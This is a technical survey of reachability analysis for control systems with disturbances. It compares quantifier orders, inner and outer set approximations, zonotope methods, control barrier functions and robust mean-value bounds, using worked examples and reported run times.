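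The intersection method takes more computing time. For a platoon of trucks with 99 state variables, Wetzlinger and Althoff compute the unavoidable set in 0.03 seconds for a single time and in 70 seconds for the whole interval. The goal sets take 0.43 and 2.2 seconds, respectively. With 150 variables, computing the unavoidable set for the interval exceeds their limit of 100 seconds, while computing the goal set for the interval takes 5.2 seconds.

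## Forward sets that every disturbance leaves reachable

Most of the sets computed so far have been backward sets. A forward set contains the states where a run can end. Its definition also quantifies over the initial state x₀, and the position of that quantifier determines whether x₀ may depend on the disturbance.

### Minimal, robust and maximal sets

Let X₀ be the set of initial states, and let φ(t; x₀, u, w) be the state at time t on the trajectory that starts at x₀ under the inputs u(·) and w(·). In their 2019 paper, Goubault and Putot define three forward sets. For a system with a control and a disturbance, these are

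- the minimal set, {z : ∀u ∀w ∃x₀, z = φ(t; x₀, u, w)};
- the robust set, {z : ∀w ∃u ∃x₀, z = φ(t; x₀, u, w)};
- the maximal set, {z : ∃u ∃w ∃x₀, z = φ(t; x₀, u, w)}.

The minimal set lies inside the robust set, which lies inside the maximal set. The definitions of the corresponding tubes add a final existential quantifier, "at some time s up to t".

In the robust set, both the control and the initial state may change with the disturbance. Suppose someone drops a buoy into a channel at a position x₀ in [−1, 1], and the current then shifts it by w, so that

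x⁺ = x₀ + w, with w in [−0.5, 0.5].

If w = 0.5, the buoy can end anywhere in [−0.5, 1.5]. If w = −0.5, it can end anywhere in [−1.5, 0.5]. The points reachable under every w form the robust set, [−0.5, 0.5]. To end at 0, the buoy must start at −w, so the right start depends on the current. Someone who must drop the buoy before knowing the current can't be sure of hitting 0 or any other given point, because the possible end points from each start form an interval one unit long.

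If the buoy also has a motor that can shift it by up to 0.25 in either direction, the minimal set is [−0.25, 0.25], the robust set is [−0.75, 0.75] and the maximal set is [−1.75, 1.75].

*Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems* (2021) describes the robust set as the intersection, over all disturbances, of the sets that the system can reach under each one. *Reachability of Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2021) uses the same construction for a system whose equations are only partly known. Its "guaranteed reachable set" is the intersection of the reachable sets of all systems consistent with what is known. The initial state is fixed, but the control may differ between candidate systems. Suppose that ẋ = gu, with u in [−1, 1], and that g is either 1 or −1. From x = 0, both candidates can reach every point of [−1, 1] within one time unit, so the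 whole interval is guaranteed reachable. But reaching 1 takes u = 1 if g = 1 and u = −1 if g = −1. A controller that doesn't know g could infer it from the direction the state moves, but after a wrong first guess it would no longer have time to reach 1.

The meaning of membership in the robust set therefore depends on how x₀ is determined. Someone who chooses x₀ after learning w can reach any point in the set. If x₀ is merely unknown, membership means only that the point is possible under every disturbance.

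*Basics of Reachability Analysis* also defines a forward set with the control first, ∃u ∀w ∃x₀. According to the chapter, its states can be reached even when the disturbance is not known in advance. The control is indeed chosen without knowing the disturbance, but the initial state can still depend on the disturbance. For the buoy without a motor, this set is again [−0.5, 0.5].

The two orders can still give different sets, for the same reason as in the backward case. If we trace trajectories back from z, the initial set takes the place of the target. With X₀ = [−0.25, 0.25] and a motor that can shift the buoy by up to 1, the robust set is [−0.75, 0.75], but the set with ∃u first is empty because the current's range does not fit inside X₀.

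### Fixing the start as well

A controller that doesn't know the disturbance and can't change its initial state needs the order ∃x₀ ∃u ∀w. An exact end point z is then in the set only if a single choice of x₀ and u leads to z under every disturbance, so the set is usually empty. One exception is the earlier system ẋ = (1 + w)u, where w changes the strength of the actuator. The control u = 0 keeps its state still under every disturbance, so the set contains all of X₀.

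The two relaxations that Goubault and Putot use in their 2023 paper, a tolerance in position and a free arrival time, can make the set larger. If any end point within δ of z counts, the buoy's set is empty until δ reaches 0.5. It then becomes the whole of [−1, 1], because a buoy dropped at z always ends within 0.5 of z. This set includes points outside the robust set, such as 0.9, which no start in X₀ reaches exactly when w = −0.5.

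A free arrival time gives the order ∃x₀ ∃u ∀w ∃s. Goubault and Putot apply this order to the earlier vehicle with speed 1 and a horizontal disturbance of up to 0.01. The vehicle starts with both coordinates in [−0.1, 0.1] and a heading in [−0.01, 0.01], and drives for at most 0.5 time units. For the horizontal coordinate alone, they find the range [−0.1, 0.595]. The upper end is the furthest start, 0.1, plus the 0.495 that the vehicle covers when the disturbance slows it most, and when the disturbance slows it less, it passes the same point earlier.

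Separate calculations for the vertical position and the heading give the ranges [−0.10875, 0.10875] and [−0.015, 0.015]. Goubault and Putot warn that such ranges cannot simply be combined into an inner approximation, since each calculation may use a different initial state and control. Here the combination would be badly wrong, because every state in the exact set has heading 0, apart from the initial states, which the vehicle occupies at time 0. The disturbance changes the arrival time, so the vehicle arrives with the same vertical position and heading in every case only if it drives exactly horizontally. A tolerance in the other coordinates gives the set some thickness, which is why Goubault and Putot combine the two relaxations.

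Goubault and colleagues use a goal region and a free arrival time. They look for starting positions from which the same vehicle is certain to reach a horizontal position between 0.49 and 1 at some time up to 0.5. They correctly find that all positions in [0.05, 0.1] qualify, but they also place all of [−0.1, 0] outside the set. This is wrong because even the slowest vehicle reaches 0.495 from 0. The exact set is [−0.005, 0.1].

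### Why the forward minimal set cannot show that a safe input exists

The forward minimal set and tube give no information about whether each initial state has a safe input. Mitchell's Proposition 5 shows that safe inputs may not exist even if the forward minimal tube from the initial states does not touch the unsafe set T, and that the tube may touch T even if they exist.

The proof covers the two ways the test can fail. If the tube misses T, then for each point of T some input keeps every trajectory away from that point, but the same input may drive trajectories into another part of T. If the tube meets T at a point z, then under every input some initial state leads to z, but a different input may keep the trajectory from that initial state out of T altogether. The safety question fixes the initial state first and concerns all of T, whereas the forward minimal tube fixes the point of T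 first and the initial state last.

Mitchell's example uses the earlier vehicle that always moves right, ẋ = (1, u) with |u| ≤ 1. The set of initial states is either a small rectangle, [0, 2] × [−2, 2], or a large one, [0, 2] × [−4, 4]. The obstacle is either small, [5, 7] × [−2, 2], or large, [5, 7] × [−4, 4].

The vehicle needs at least three time units to get from an initial state to the obstacle, and in that time it can move three units up or down. This is enough to clear the small obstacle from any initial state, by driving up from the upper half and down from the lower half, but not enough to clear the large obstacle from (2, 0).

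The forward minimal tube consists of the initial rectangle and a triangle attached to its right side. The triangle narrows by one unit at the top and one at the bottom for each unit travelled, because inputs can shift the rectangle that far up or down. Its tip is at (4, 0) for the small rectangle and at (6, 0) for the large one. Only the tube from the large rectangle reaches the obstacles, which begin at 5.

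| Initial states | Obstacle | Does the forward minimal tube meet the obstacle? | Does every initial state have a safe input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No | Yes |
| Large | Small | Yes | Yes |
| Small | Large | No | No |
| Large | Large | Yes | No |

The third row is dangerous because driving up at full speed keeps every vehicle from the small rectangle away from the point (5, 0) but takes the one that started at (2, 0) to (5, 3), which is also in the large obstacle. The second row is a false alarm because a vehicle from (2, −3.5) hits the small obstacle at (5, −0.5) under the input u = 1 but could have passed below it by driving straight ahead.

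The backward minimal tube gives the right answer in all four cases. For the small obstacle, its tip is at (3, 0), to the right of both initial rectangles. For the large obstacle, the tip is at (1, 0), inside both rectangles.

If the forward tube meets the obstacle, every input takes at least one initial state into the obstacle, so no single input is safe for all the initial states. This matters for a controller that cannot measure its initial state. The converse is false. In the first row, the tube misses the obstacle, yet no single input is safe for all the initial states.

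In one dimension the converse can hold. Goubault and Putot study a car whose controller steers it toward position 1, with two uncertain gains: K_p, which multiplies the remaining distance, and K_d, which multiplies the speed. They find that an outer approximation of the minimal tube does not touch the region x ≥ 0.95 in the first four seconds, and conclude that some values of the gains keep the car out of that region from every initial state. Mitchell's result shows that such arguments are invalid in general. This one works if the tube describes position alone, because a car that starts left of 0.95 must pass through that point to enter the region. The argument also needs a true tube, since separate time slices would allow different gains at each time.

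### What a robust inner approximation proves

If a point z lies in an inner approximation of the robust set, then for every disturbance some initial state and some control bring the system to z. So if the approximation intersects a region K, at least one point of K is reachable whatever the disturbance, and if it contains K, every point of K is. Goubault and Putot call the second property "sweep-avoid" when the system also stays clear of an unsafe set. This property is useful in path planning, where a vehicle may need to be able to reach every part of an area.

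They illustrate both with a cannon that fires over a wall. The bullet's mass, between 11 and 15 grams, is the disturbance. The launch speed (181 to 185 metres per second) and launch angle (2.5 to 3.5 degrees) are part of the initial state. Air resistance slows a light bullet more than a heavy one, so the same launch leads to different heights.

The wall occupies heights up to 2 metres between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds after firing. An outer approximation of the maximal set stays above it, so no launch in the permitted range hits the wall, whatever the mass. The first target consists of all heights from 3 to 4 metres between 0.75 and 1 second. The robust inner approximation contains the whole target, so for every mass and every height and time in the target, some launch clears the wall and puts the bullet at that height at that time.

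The robust inner approximation overlaps a second, moving target only from 0.3 to 1.2 seconds. During that period, some part of the target is reachable for every mass. The outer approximation overlaps the target until 1.35 seconds, so reachability is undecided for the last 0.15 seconds.

A gunner can use these results directly only by weighing each bullet and choosing a launch for that mass, because the proof allows a different launch for each mass. To be sure of hitting the first target without knowing the mass, the gunner would need one launch that works for every mass (the order ∃x₀ ∀w), which requires a target band wide enough for the spread in heights.

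A robust inner approximation can confirm that a system can reach an unsafe region. An outer approximation may touch the region only because it is too large, but if the inner approximation also touches it, then for every disturbance, some initial state and some control lead into the region. In the car example, Goubault and Putot show that for every K_d in its range, some K_p and some initial state bring the car to x ≥ 0.95 within four seconds. They cannot prove the corresponding claim with the roles of the two gains exchanged. Neither result determines whether a controller could have avoided the region.

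### The inevitable forward reachable tube

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors*, use a forward set for a different purpose, to construct a region in which a controller can keep the system. Such a region is called a robust controlled invariant set if the controller can keep the system in it whatever the disturbance does.

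They define the inevitable forward reachable tube of an open set C. A state x belongs to the tube if, for some disturbance strategy γ and some length of time, every control history that ends at x has passed through C within that time. The quantifier order is ∃γ ∀u ∃s ∃x₀, with x₀ in C. In the robust forward tube, whose order is ∀w ∃u ∃x₀ ∃s, the control adds states and the disturbance removes them. These roles are reversed in the inevitable tube, where the control removes states through histories that avoid C. Without a disturbance, the inevitable tube is Mitchell's forward minimal tube with no limit on time.

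The information rule is also reversed in time, because the definition fixes the final state and traces the trajectory into the past. At each moment, the strategy may use the control at that moment and at later moments up to the arrival at x, but not at earlier ones. No physical disturbance has information about later controls.

The main result of Choi and colleagues is that the tube together with its boundary is the smallest robust controlled invariant set that contains C, if the boundary is smooth (continuously differentiable). Close to any point on a smooth boundary, the boundary is nearly flat. By the definition of the tube, some control makes the backward motion there point away from the set or along the boundary for every disturbance. The forward motion under the same control therefore points into the set or along the boundary.

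This argument fails at a corner, because the opposite of a direction that leaves the set need not enter it. In Mitchell's vehicle example, the tube from the small rectangle ends in a corner at (4, 0), and a vehicle there has to leave because it always moves right. Choi and colleagues call this a leak. They find the same problem for a cart with bounded acceleration when C is a disc in the position-velocity plane, where the tube has two corners through which trajectories escape.

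Even then, the tube is a lower bound. Choi and colleagues prove that every robust controlled invariant set that contains C and has a smooth boundary also contains the tube. An outer approximation of the tube is therefore the useful one, provided it is itself invariant and stays within the system's constraints. An inner approximation is not guaranteed to be invariant.

The connection with control barrier functions comes from a number assigned to each state. A control barrier function h is positive inside a safe set and zero on its boundary, and satisfies

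max_u min_w ∇h · f(x, u, w) ≥ −λh(x)

for some constant λ > 0. (Choi and colleagues also treat more general right-hand sides.) Some control can then keep h from falling faster than the exponential e^(−λt), so the state slows its approach to the boundary. Choi and colleagues score each state by how far inside C its past trajectory has been, and give less weight to visits further in the past. This score satisfies the inequality wherever it is differentiable. If it is continuously differentiable throughout the tube, it is a control barrier function. Conversely, every control barrier function that satisfies the inequality above is the score for its own safe set. The usual discounted score for a backward tube is zero throughout the safe set, so its gradient there cannot guide the controller.

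For the cart, Choi and colleagues trained a neural network to find a smooth invariant set between a disc of radius 4 and a disc of radius 9. The rate of change of h under the best control and worst disturbance should be at least zero everywhere on the boundary, but its lowest value was about −0.0002. The learned set is therefore close to invariant, but the training did not prove that it is invariant.

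## Inner approximations for linear systems: the order of adding and subtracting sets

For linear systems, an engineer can compute inner approximations that come with a proof, using little more than the Minkowski sum and difference. Linearity makes this possible because it separates the effects of the two inputs. The solution of ẋ = Ax + Bu + Ew at time t is

x(t) = e^{At}x₀ + z_u + z_w.

The matrix e^{At} maps the initial state to the state the system would reach at time t without inputs. The control adds z_u, the integral of e^{A(t−s)}Bu(s) over s from 0 to t, and the disturbance adds z_w, the same integral with Ew(s) in place of Bu(s). Let Z_U and Z_W be the sets of all values z_u and z_w can take.

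At a fixed time t, this looks like a single step that starts from e^{At}x₀ and has the inputs z_u and z_w. The one-step argument therefore applies, and it gives the two formulas that Wetzlinger and Althoff prove for a target T:

- ∃u∀w: e^{−At}((T ⊖ Z_W) ⊕ (−Z_U));
- ∀u∃w: e^{−At}((T ⊕ (−Z_W)) ⊖ Z_U).

The order of the quantifiers has become the order of ⊕ and ⊖, with the input quantified last acting on the target first.

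### Approximating the effect of an input

Z_U and Z_W usually have curved boundaries, so a program has to approximate them. One example is a cart with position p and velocity v, where ṗ = v, v̇ = u, and the acceleration u ranges over [−1, 1]. After one time unit, Z_U is a lens-shaped region of area 2/3 in the position–velocity plane. Its tips, (½, 1) and (−½, −1), are the effects of constant full acceleration in each direction.

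For an inner approximation, Wetzlinger and Althoff use only inputs that stay constant during each time step. With a single step, this gives the line segment between the two tips. For an outer approximation, they expand the matrix exponential as a power series, add up the sets from its terms as if the input could take a different value in each term, and add a bound on the terms left out. For the cart, this gives the rectangle [−½, ½] × [−1, 1].

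Shorter steps improve both approximations:

| Time steps | Area of inner approximation | Exact area | Area of outer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.667 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.687 |

In general, the distance between each approximation and the exact set falls at least in proportion to the length of the step.

### Which effect to enlarge and which to shrink

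The rounding rule for the ranges U and W also applies to their accumulated effects. For an inner approximation, the program must shrink the effect of the input under ∃ and enlarge the effect of the input under ∀. This is because A ⊕ B grows when either set grows, while A ⊖ B grows with A but shrinks when B grows.

| Wanted set | Effect of the control | Effect of the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Inner approximation of ∃u∀w | Shrink | Enlarge |
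| Outer approximation of ∃u∀w | Enlarge | Shrink |
| Inner approximation of ∀u∃w | Enlarge | Shrink |
| Outer approximation of ∀u∃w | Shrink | Enlarge |

Every row treats the two inputs differently, whereas a standard tool for forward reachability enlarges the effects of all inputs for an outer approximation and shrinks them all for an inner one. Either operation can give a wrong answer here.

Suppose that a disturbance w in [−½, ½] also accelerates the cart, so that v̇ = u + w. The goal is to have |p| ≤ ½ and |v| ≤ ½ at time 1. With one time step, the enlarged effect of the disturbance is [−¼, ¼] × [−½, ½], and subtracting it from the goal leaves the segment [−¼, ¼] × {0}. If the program enlarges the control's effect too, the final sum is [−¾, ¾] × [−1, 1]. This rectangle contains (−¾, 1), which corresponds to a cart that starts at position −1.75 with velocity 1. That cart can't reach the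 goal even without a disturbance, because if it brakes enough to end with a velocity of ½, its final position is at most −0.81.

With the correct rounding, the program adds only the segment between the tips of the lens. The resulting set has area 1, compared with 1.67 for the exact set and 3 for the wrong one. A second time step raises the area of the correctly rounded set to 1.5.

Shrinking both effects can be worse. Let the goal be the slanted strip where p is within 0.1 of v/2 and |v| ≤ 1. A constant disturbance changes p by half as much as it changes v, so it moves the state only along the strip. A program restricted to constant controls and disturbances therefore returns every state with |p − v/2| ≤ 0.1 and |v| ≤ 1.5, where p and v are the values the cart would have at time 1 without controls or disturbances. But the exact ∃u∀w set is empty. A disturbance that pushes forward for the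 first half of the time and backward for the second half moves the cart by ⅛ without changing its final velocity, and the opposite disturbance moves it by −⅛. No control can keep both outcomes in the strip, because they are 0.25 apart and the strip is only 0.2 wide at any given velocity.

The set operations themselves can also spoil the guarantee. Yang and Ozay point out that an earlier method by Althoff for subtracting one zonotope from another comes with no guarantee that its result is an inner or an outer approximation. (A zonotope is a Minkowski sum of line segments. A program stores its centre and half of each segment as a vector, called a generator.)

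### Why adding first is harder

How hard each operation in the two formulas is to compute depends on how the program stores the sets. If it stores a polytope (a bounded polyhedron) as a list of faces, subtracting a zonotope only requires moving each face inward. Adding a zonotope to such a polytope is harder, because the sum can have many new faces, and no known algorithm finds them all in polynomial time. But adding two zonotopes only requires joining their lists of generators.

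The ∃u∀w formula is convenient because the subtraction comes before the addition. Wetzlinger and Althoff subtract the disturbance's effect from the faces of the target, then convert the result exactly to a constrained zonotope, which is a zonotope with linear conditions on how far each generator may extend. Adding the control's effect is then easy. The only errors come from approximating Z_U and Z_W.

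In the ∀u∃w formula, the sum is computed first and must be in a form that lists its faces, because the subtraction needs them. For an outer approximation, Wetzlinger and Althoff keep the target's faces and move each one outward by the extent of −Z_W in that direction. The true sum may have other faces, but omitting them can only enlarge the set, so the result contains the true sum. Adding faces in more directions makes the result tighter.

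For an inner approximation, they exchange the two operations, using the inclusion

(S₁ ⊕ S₂) ⊖ S₃ ⊇ (S₁ ⊖ S₃) ⊕ S₂.

To prove the inclusion, take a point a + b from the right-hand side, with a in S₁ ⊖ S₃ and b in S₂. For every c in S₃, the point a + c lies in S₁, so a + b + c lies in S₁ ⊕ S₂. Therefore a + b belongs to the left-hand side. With S₁ = T, S₂ = −Z_W and S₃ = Z_U, the subtraction comes first on the right-hand side, which is easy to compute.

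The exchange also changes the quantifier order. The right-hand side is the formula for ∃w∀u, so the inclusion is the geometric form of ∃w∀u ⊆ ∀u∃w. The difference can be large. When the boat's diamond is a rock, the exchanged formula gives only a line segment, while the unavoidable set is the smaller diamond. The outer method gives this smaller diamond exactly, because moving the rock's four faces outward by 0.5 and then inward by 1 leaves |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 0.5.

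### What remains as the time step shrinks

Shorter time steps remove the errors in Z_U and Z_W but not the error from exchanging the operations. The boat has A = 0, so its Z_U and Z_W are exact for any step, yet the inner approximation of its unavoidable set still has area 0. An error can also remain in the outer approximation of a ∀u∃w set, though Wetzlinger and Althoff can make that error as small as they like in any direction they include.

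For the ∃u∀w set at a fixed time, they conclude that the error of both approximations tends to zero. This requires a target that can contain Z_W with some margin. Let ẋ = −x + u + w, with both inputs in [−1, 1], and stop at time ln 2, when the state would have halved without inputs. Then Z_U and Z_W both equal [−½, ½]. For T = [−½, ½], the difference T ⊖ Z_W is the single point 0, and the exact ∃u∀w set is [−1, 1]. But for every step length, their outer approximation of Z_W is slightly wider than T, so the computed inner approximation is empty. With T = [−0.6, 0.6], short enough steps give a non-empty set that approaches the exact one.

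*Toward Automated Verification of Dynamical Systems Using Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis* (Wetzlinger, 2024) lists explicit error bounds for these backward sets as an open problem. Wetzlinger's forward algorithms set their own step length to meet a required accuracy, but a program can't do this for the backward sets without such bounds.

### Run times and accuracy

Wetzlinger and Althoff tested their algorithms in MATLAB on a six-core computer. The first test was a pursuit game with four state variables, the relative positions and velocities of two players in the plane. They compared the results over the interval from 0 to 1 with those of a Hamilton–Jacobi program:

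| Method | Unavoidable set | Goal set |
|---|---|---|
| Set operations, 100 time steps | 0.11 s | 0.12 s |
| Hamilton–Jacobi, 15 grid points per variable | 2.4 s | 2.4 s |
| Hamilton–Jacobi, 35 grid points per variable | 197 s | 194 s |

The two methods gave similar sets. As the grid became finer, the Hamilton–Jacobi unavoidable set shrank and its goal set grew. The grid must cover the whole set, so the user needs a rough idea of the set before computing it. However, the Hamilton–Jacobi method also handles nonlinear systems.

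The next two tests used linear models of quadrotors. The first had six state variables, and the unsafe states were those with a height of at most 0.1 and a downward velocity. Computing the unavoidable set for a horizon of 0.5 took 2.4 seconds. The set shrank when Wetzlinger and Althoff doubled the range of the thrust and grew when they enlarged one of the disturbances tenfold. The second model had twelve state variables, and the goal was a region in which a known controller can keep the quadrotor. Computing the goal set with 1000 time steps took 6.3 seconds.

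The truck platoon shows how far the method scales. The only disturbance is the acceleration of the leading truck, and the horizon is 2 seconds. With a limit of 100 seconds per computation, the larger platoons gave these run times:

| State variables | Unavoidable set, fixed time | Goal set, fixed time | Goal set, time interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.42 s | 2.7 s | 22 s |
| 600 | 2.3 s | 13 s | over the limit |
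| 999 | 11 s | 45 s | over the limit |
| 2001 | 84 s | over the limit | over the limit |

Only the four-variable game was compared with another method. The larger tests show that the computation is fast, and the quadrotor sets change in the expected direction when the inputs change, but nobody has measured how close these sets are to the exact ones.

### Whole plans and feedback

Z_U and Z_W contain the effects accumulated up to the final time, so the ∃u∀w formula of Wetzlinger and Althoff gives the blind-plan set. This set can leave out states from which a controller with feedback would succeed.

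In the pursuit game, the two players' inputs have exactly the same range of effects on the relative motion, so Z_U = Z_W. A player with feedback can cancel the opponent's deviations almost as they occur, so the feedback set for time 1 is the whole target, moved back along the players' average motion. For a blind plan, (T ⊖ Z_W) ⊕ (−Z_U) replaces the whole target. In each position–velocity plane, this removes two corners of the target that are too narrow for the lens-shaped Z_W and make up 12% of the area. The exact blind-plan set therefore has about 23% less volume in four dimensions than the feedback set. The Hamilton–Jacobi program computes sets with feedback, and Wetzlinger and Althoff attribute part of the small differences between the two methods to their different definitions.

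For an unsafe target T, the ∀u∃w definition lets the disturbance depend on the entire control plan. The resulting set contains every state from which a feedback controller cannot avoid T, so an outer approximation of it is also safe to use with feedback. An inner approximation of a ∀u∃w set does not generally show that a feedback controller will fail. The inner approximation that Wetzlinger and Althoff compute does show this, because it lies inside the ∃w∀u set, where a single disturbance function drives the system into T under every control.

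Wetzlinger explains that a computation with feedback would need a Minkowski sum and a Minkowski difference in every time step, instead of one of each at the end. This is a problem for the set representations because the set is a constrained zonotope after the first step, but the next subtraction needs a list of its faces.

In discrete time, Yang and Ozay avoid the conversion by storing every set as a zonotope and approximating the difference. At each step, they enclose the disturbance's effect in a zonotope whose generators are shortened copies of the current set's generators. A linear program finds suitable lengths. Subtracting this enclosure only shortens the current set's generators. If the enclosure uses a fraction α of a generator, the difference keeps the fraction 1 − α. The enclosure enlarges the effect of the input under ∀, as the rounding rule requires.

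The boat's mooring area has the generators (½, ½) and (½, −½). To enclose the north–south current, the program must use half of each, which gives a diamond much larger than the current's segment. Subtracting this diamond from the mooring area leaves half of each generator, which is the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 0.5. Here that equals the exact difference between the mooring area and the current, but in general the method loses some states.

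Adding the control's effect increases the number of generators at every step. To limit this number, Yang and Ozay replace two generators by their sum or difference, which always gives a subset and so preserves the inner approximation. They tested the method on two aircraft models with six state variables each. Exact subtraction and the approximate subtraction in the CORA toolbox both got stuck at the third backward step, while their method continued beyond step 39. For a system with ten state variables, they computed 50 steps and derived a feedback controller. In a simulated run with random disturbances, the controller brought the system into a small target.

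*Efficient Backward Reachability Using the Minkowski Difference of Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) applies the same recursion to constrained zonotopes, which also let the program intersect each set with bounds on the state. Again, the sum and the intersection are easy to compute, and only the difference needs an inner approximation.

### Chaining short steps to stay within constraints

The discriminating kernel requires the state to satisfy the constraints throughout, not just to arrive at a final time. In *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems*, Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues build an inner approximation of this kernel from many short reachability problems, each with feedback.

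Let K be the set of states that satisfy the constraints, and let M be an upper bound on the speed at which the state can move within K. Divide the horizon into steps of length δ, and let K↓ contain the points of K that are at least Mδ away from the outside of K. Start with S = K↓ and repeat

S ← K↓ ∩ Reach_δ(S)

once for each step. Here Reach_δ(S) contains the states from which a feedback control can bring the system into S after exactly time δ, against every nonanticipative disturbance strategy.

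From any state in the final set, a controller can bring the system into K↓ at the end of every step. Between these times the state moves less than Mδ, so the margin keeps it in K at all times, even though the reach sets are computed only at separate times.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the margin shrinks the computed set. Let ẋ = x + u + w, with u in [−1, 1], w in [−½, ½] and K = [−1, 1], so the speed in K is at most 2.5. For a horizon of one time unit, the exact kernel is about [−0.684, 0.684]. The recursion gives [−0.592, 0.592] with steps of 0.1 and [−0.675, 0.675] with steps of 0.01. In general, Kaynama and colleagues prove that, with short enough steps, the recursion can find every state from which the system can stay in the interior of K.

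For large linear systems, the program represents the sets by ellipsoids. Known formulas give an ellipsoid inside Reach_δ(S) that touches its boundary in a chosen direction. The intersection of this ellipsoid with K↓ is generally not an ellipsoid, so the program replaces the intersection with the largest-volume ellipsoid inside it. It repeats the recursion for several directions and takes the union of the results. Each replacement loses some states, and shorter steps require more replacements. Shorter steps still gave more accurate results in the experiments, probably because K↓ is then larger and the sets change less from one step to the next.

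The largest example is a quadrotor with twelve state variables and a wind disturbance. It must keep its speed, angles and position within limits for 2 seconds. With 200 time steps and 15 random directions, the computation took 35 minutes on a computer with 3 GB of memory. Run time grows roughly with the cube of the number of state variables, and in proportion to the number of steps and directions.

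A finite computation can sometimes prove safety for unlimited time. If one of the ellipsoids, S, lies inside the ellipsoid computed for Reach_δ(S), the controller can return the state to S repeatedly. The state may leave S between visits, so S need not be invariant, but the union of the reach sets computed over that one step is a robust controlled invariant set. In a planar example with 100 steps and a single direction, the condition held at the 94th step, and Kaynama and colleagues could discard all the other sets.

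## Inner approximations for nonlinear systems, and longer chains of quantifiers

In a linear system, the effects of the control and the disturbance add up. In a nonlinear system, the effect of one input can depend on the value of the other, so there is no fixed set Z_U to add or Z_W to subtract. The rounding rule still works if derivatives are used to find the least and the most that each input can change the result.

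### The robust mean-value theorem

In 2020, Goubault and Putot, in *Robust under-approximations and application to reachability of non-linear control systems with disturbances*, proved bounds of this kind for

{z : ∀w ∃u, z = f(w, u)},

the forward robust set, in which the control may depend on the disturbance. The function f is smooth and returns a single number. Let f₀ be its value at the centre of both input ranges, and let r_u and r_w be half the lengths of the ranges. The "slope" in an input is the absolute value of the partial derivative of f with respect to that input. The bounds are

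- inner: f₀ ± (smallest control slope × r_u − largest disturbance slope × r_w);
- outer: f₀ ± (largest control slope × r_u − smallest disturbance slope × r_w).

If a bracket is negative, the interval is empty. An empty outer approximation proves that the exact set is empty, but the exact set can be nonempty even when its inner approximation is empty.

The control widens the interval because, for any fixed w, moving u from the centre to one end of its range raises f by at least the smallest slope times r_u, and moving it to the other end lowers f by at least as much. Since f is continuous, it takes every value in between. The disturbance narrows the interval because z must be reachable for every w. The proof splits f(w, u) into its value with u at the centre and the change caused by moving u from there. The bound on the control slope must therefore hold for all values of both inputs, but the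 bound on the disturbance slope only has to hold for all w with u at the centre.

Take f = u² − 2w, with the control u and the disturbance w both in [2, 3]. For a given w, the control can produce every value from 4 − 2w to 9 − 2w. The values common to all w form the exact set, [0, 3]. At the centre, f₀ = 1.25. The control slope 2u lies between 4 and 6, the disturbance slope has magnitude 2, and both input intervals have half-length 0.5. The inner approximation is therefore 1.25 ± (2 − 1) = [0.25, 2.25], and the outer one is 1.25 ± (3 − 1) = [−0.75, 3.25].

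### When the inner approximation collapses

Now let f = wu, with w in [3, 5] and u in [1, 3]. For each w, the control can produce every value from w to 3w, so the exact set is [5, 9]. Goubault and Putot (2019) bound both slopes over the full ranges. The control slope is w, which is at least 3, and the disturbance slope is u, which is at most 3. The inner half-width is therefore 3 − 3 = 0, and the inner approximation is only the point 8, the value of f at the midpoints. The outer approximation is 8 ± (5 − 1) = [4, 12].

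Part of this loss comes from measuring the disturbance's effect at u = 3. The 2020 theorem measures it only at the central control, u = 2, where the slope is exactly 2. This improves the bounds to [7, 9] and [5, 11].

The rest comes from centring the interval on f₀ = 8, whereas the exact set is centred on 7. No larger interval centred on 8 fits inside [5, 9]. If w ranges over [2.5, 5.5] instead, the exact set is [5.5, 7.5], which does not contain 8, so the inner approximation is empty.

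The inner approximation also collapses when the slope passes through zero. For f = u² with u in [−1, 1], the smallest absolute slope is 0, so the inner approximation is the single point 0, although f takes every value in [0, 1]. *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems* offers two refinements, one of which uses a second-order Taylor expansion and treats its remainder as a disturbance. For x³ + x² + x + 1 on [−¼, ¼], whose exact range is about [0.797, 1.328], this enlarges the inner approximation from [0.875, 1.125] to about [0.859, 1.25].

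The other is to divide the input ranges into shells around the centre and bound the slope separately in each shell. For u² − 2w, two shells give [0.125, 2.375]. With more shells, the result approaches [0, 2.5], the largest interval centred on 1.25 that fits in the exact set. The published formula for the inner approximation is valid only if the slope does not change sign. For u² on [−1, 1], where the slope does change sign, two shells would give [−½, ½], which includes negative values that u² never takes.

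### Several outputs at once

A state usually has several coordinates, and inner approximations computed separately for each coordinate cannot simply be combined, because they may rely on different values of the same variable.

Goubault and Putot therefore assign each variable under ∃ to one coordinate and put it under ∀ in the calculations for the other coordinates. Each coordinate's variables can then be chosen to suit any values of the other coordinates' variables. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous map from a box to itself leaves some point unmoved, shows that these choices can all hold at once.

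They apply this to the pair

5x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂ − 4 and x₁² + 5x₂² − 2x₁x₂ − 4,

with x₁ and x₂ between 0.9 and 1.1. The first function has a slope of at least 6.8 in x₁ and at most 0.4 in x₂, and the second has the same slopes with the variables exchanged. If x₁ serves the first function and x₂ the second, each interval has half-width 0.1 × 6.8 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.64. The pair therefore takes every value in the square [−0.64, 0.64]². The outer approximation is [−0.96, 0.96]². Exchanging the assignments gives an empty inner approximation.

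A full-dimensional box needs at least as many variables under ∃ as coordinates. If the exact set is a thin slanted region, an axis-aligned box may not fit inside it, so Goubault and Putot first change coordinates and compute a slanted box.

### From a formula to a differential equation

For a differential equation, f is the state at time t as a function of the initial state and the inputs. There is usually no formula for it, but the theorem needs only two enclosures:

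- one for the trajectory that starts at the central initial state and uses the central inputs;
- one for the sensitivities, meaning the derivatives of the state at time t with respect to each initial coordinate and each input.

Differentiating the original differential equation gives one for the sensitivities, so a standard outer method can enclose both the solutions and the sensitivities. Goubault and Putot use Taylor models, which are polynomials in time with an interval that bounds the remainder.

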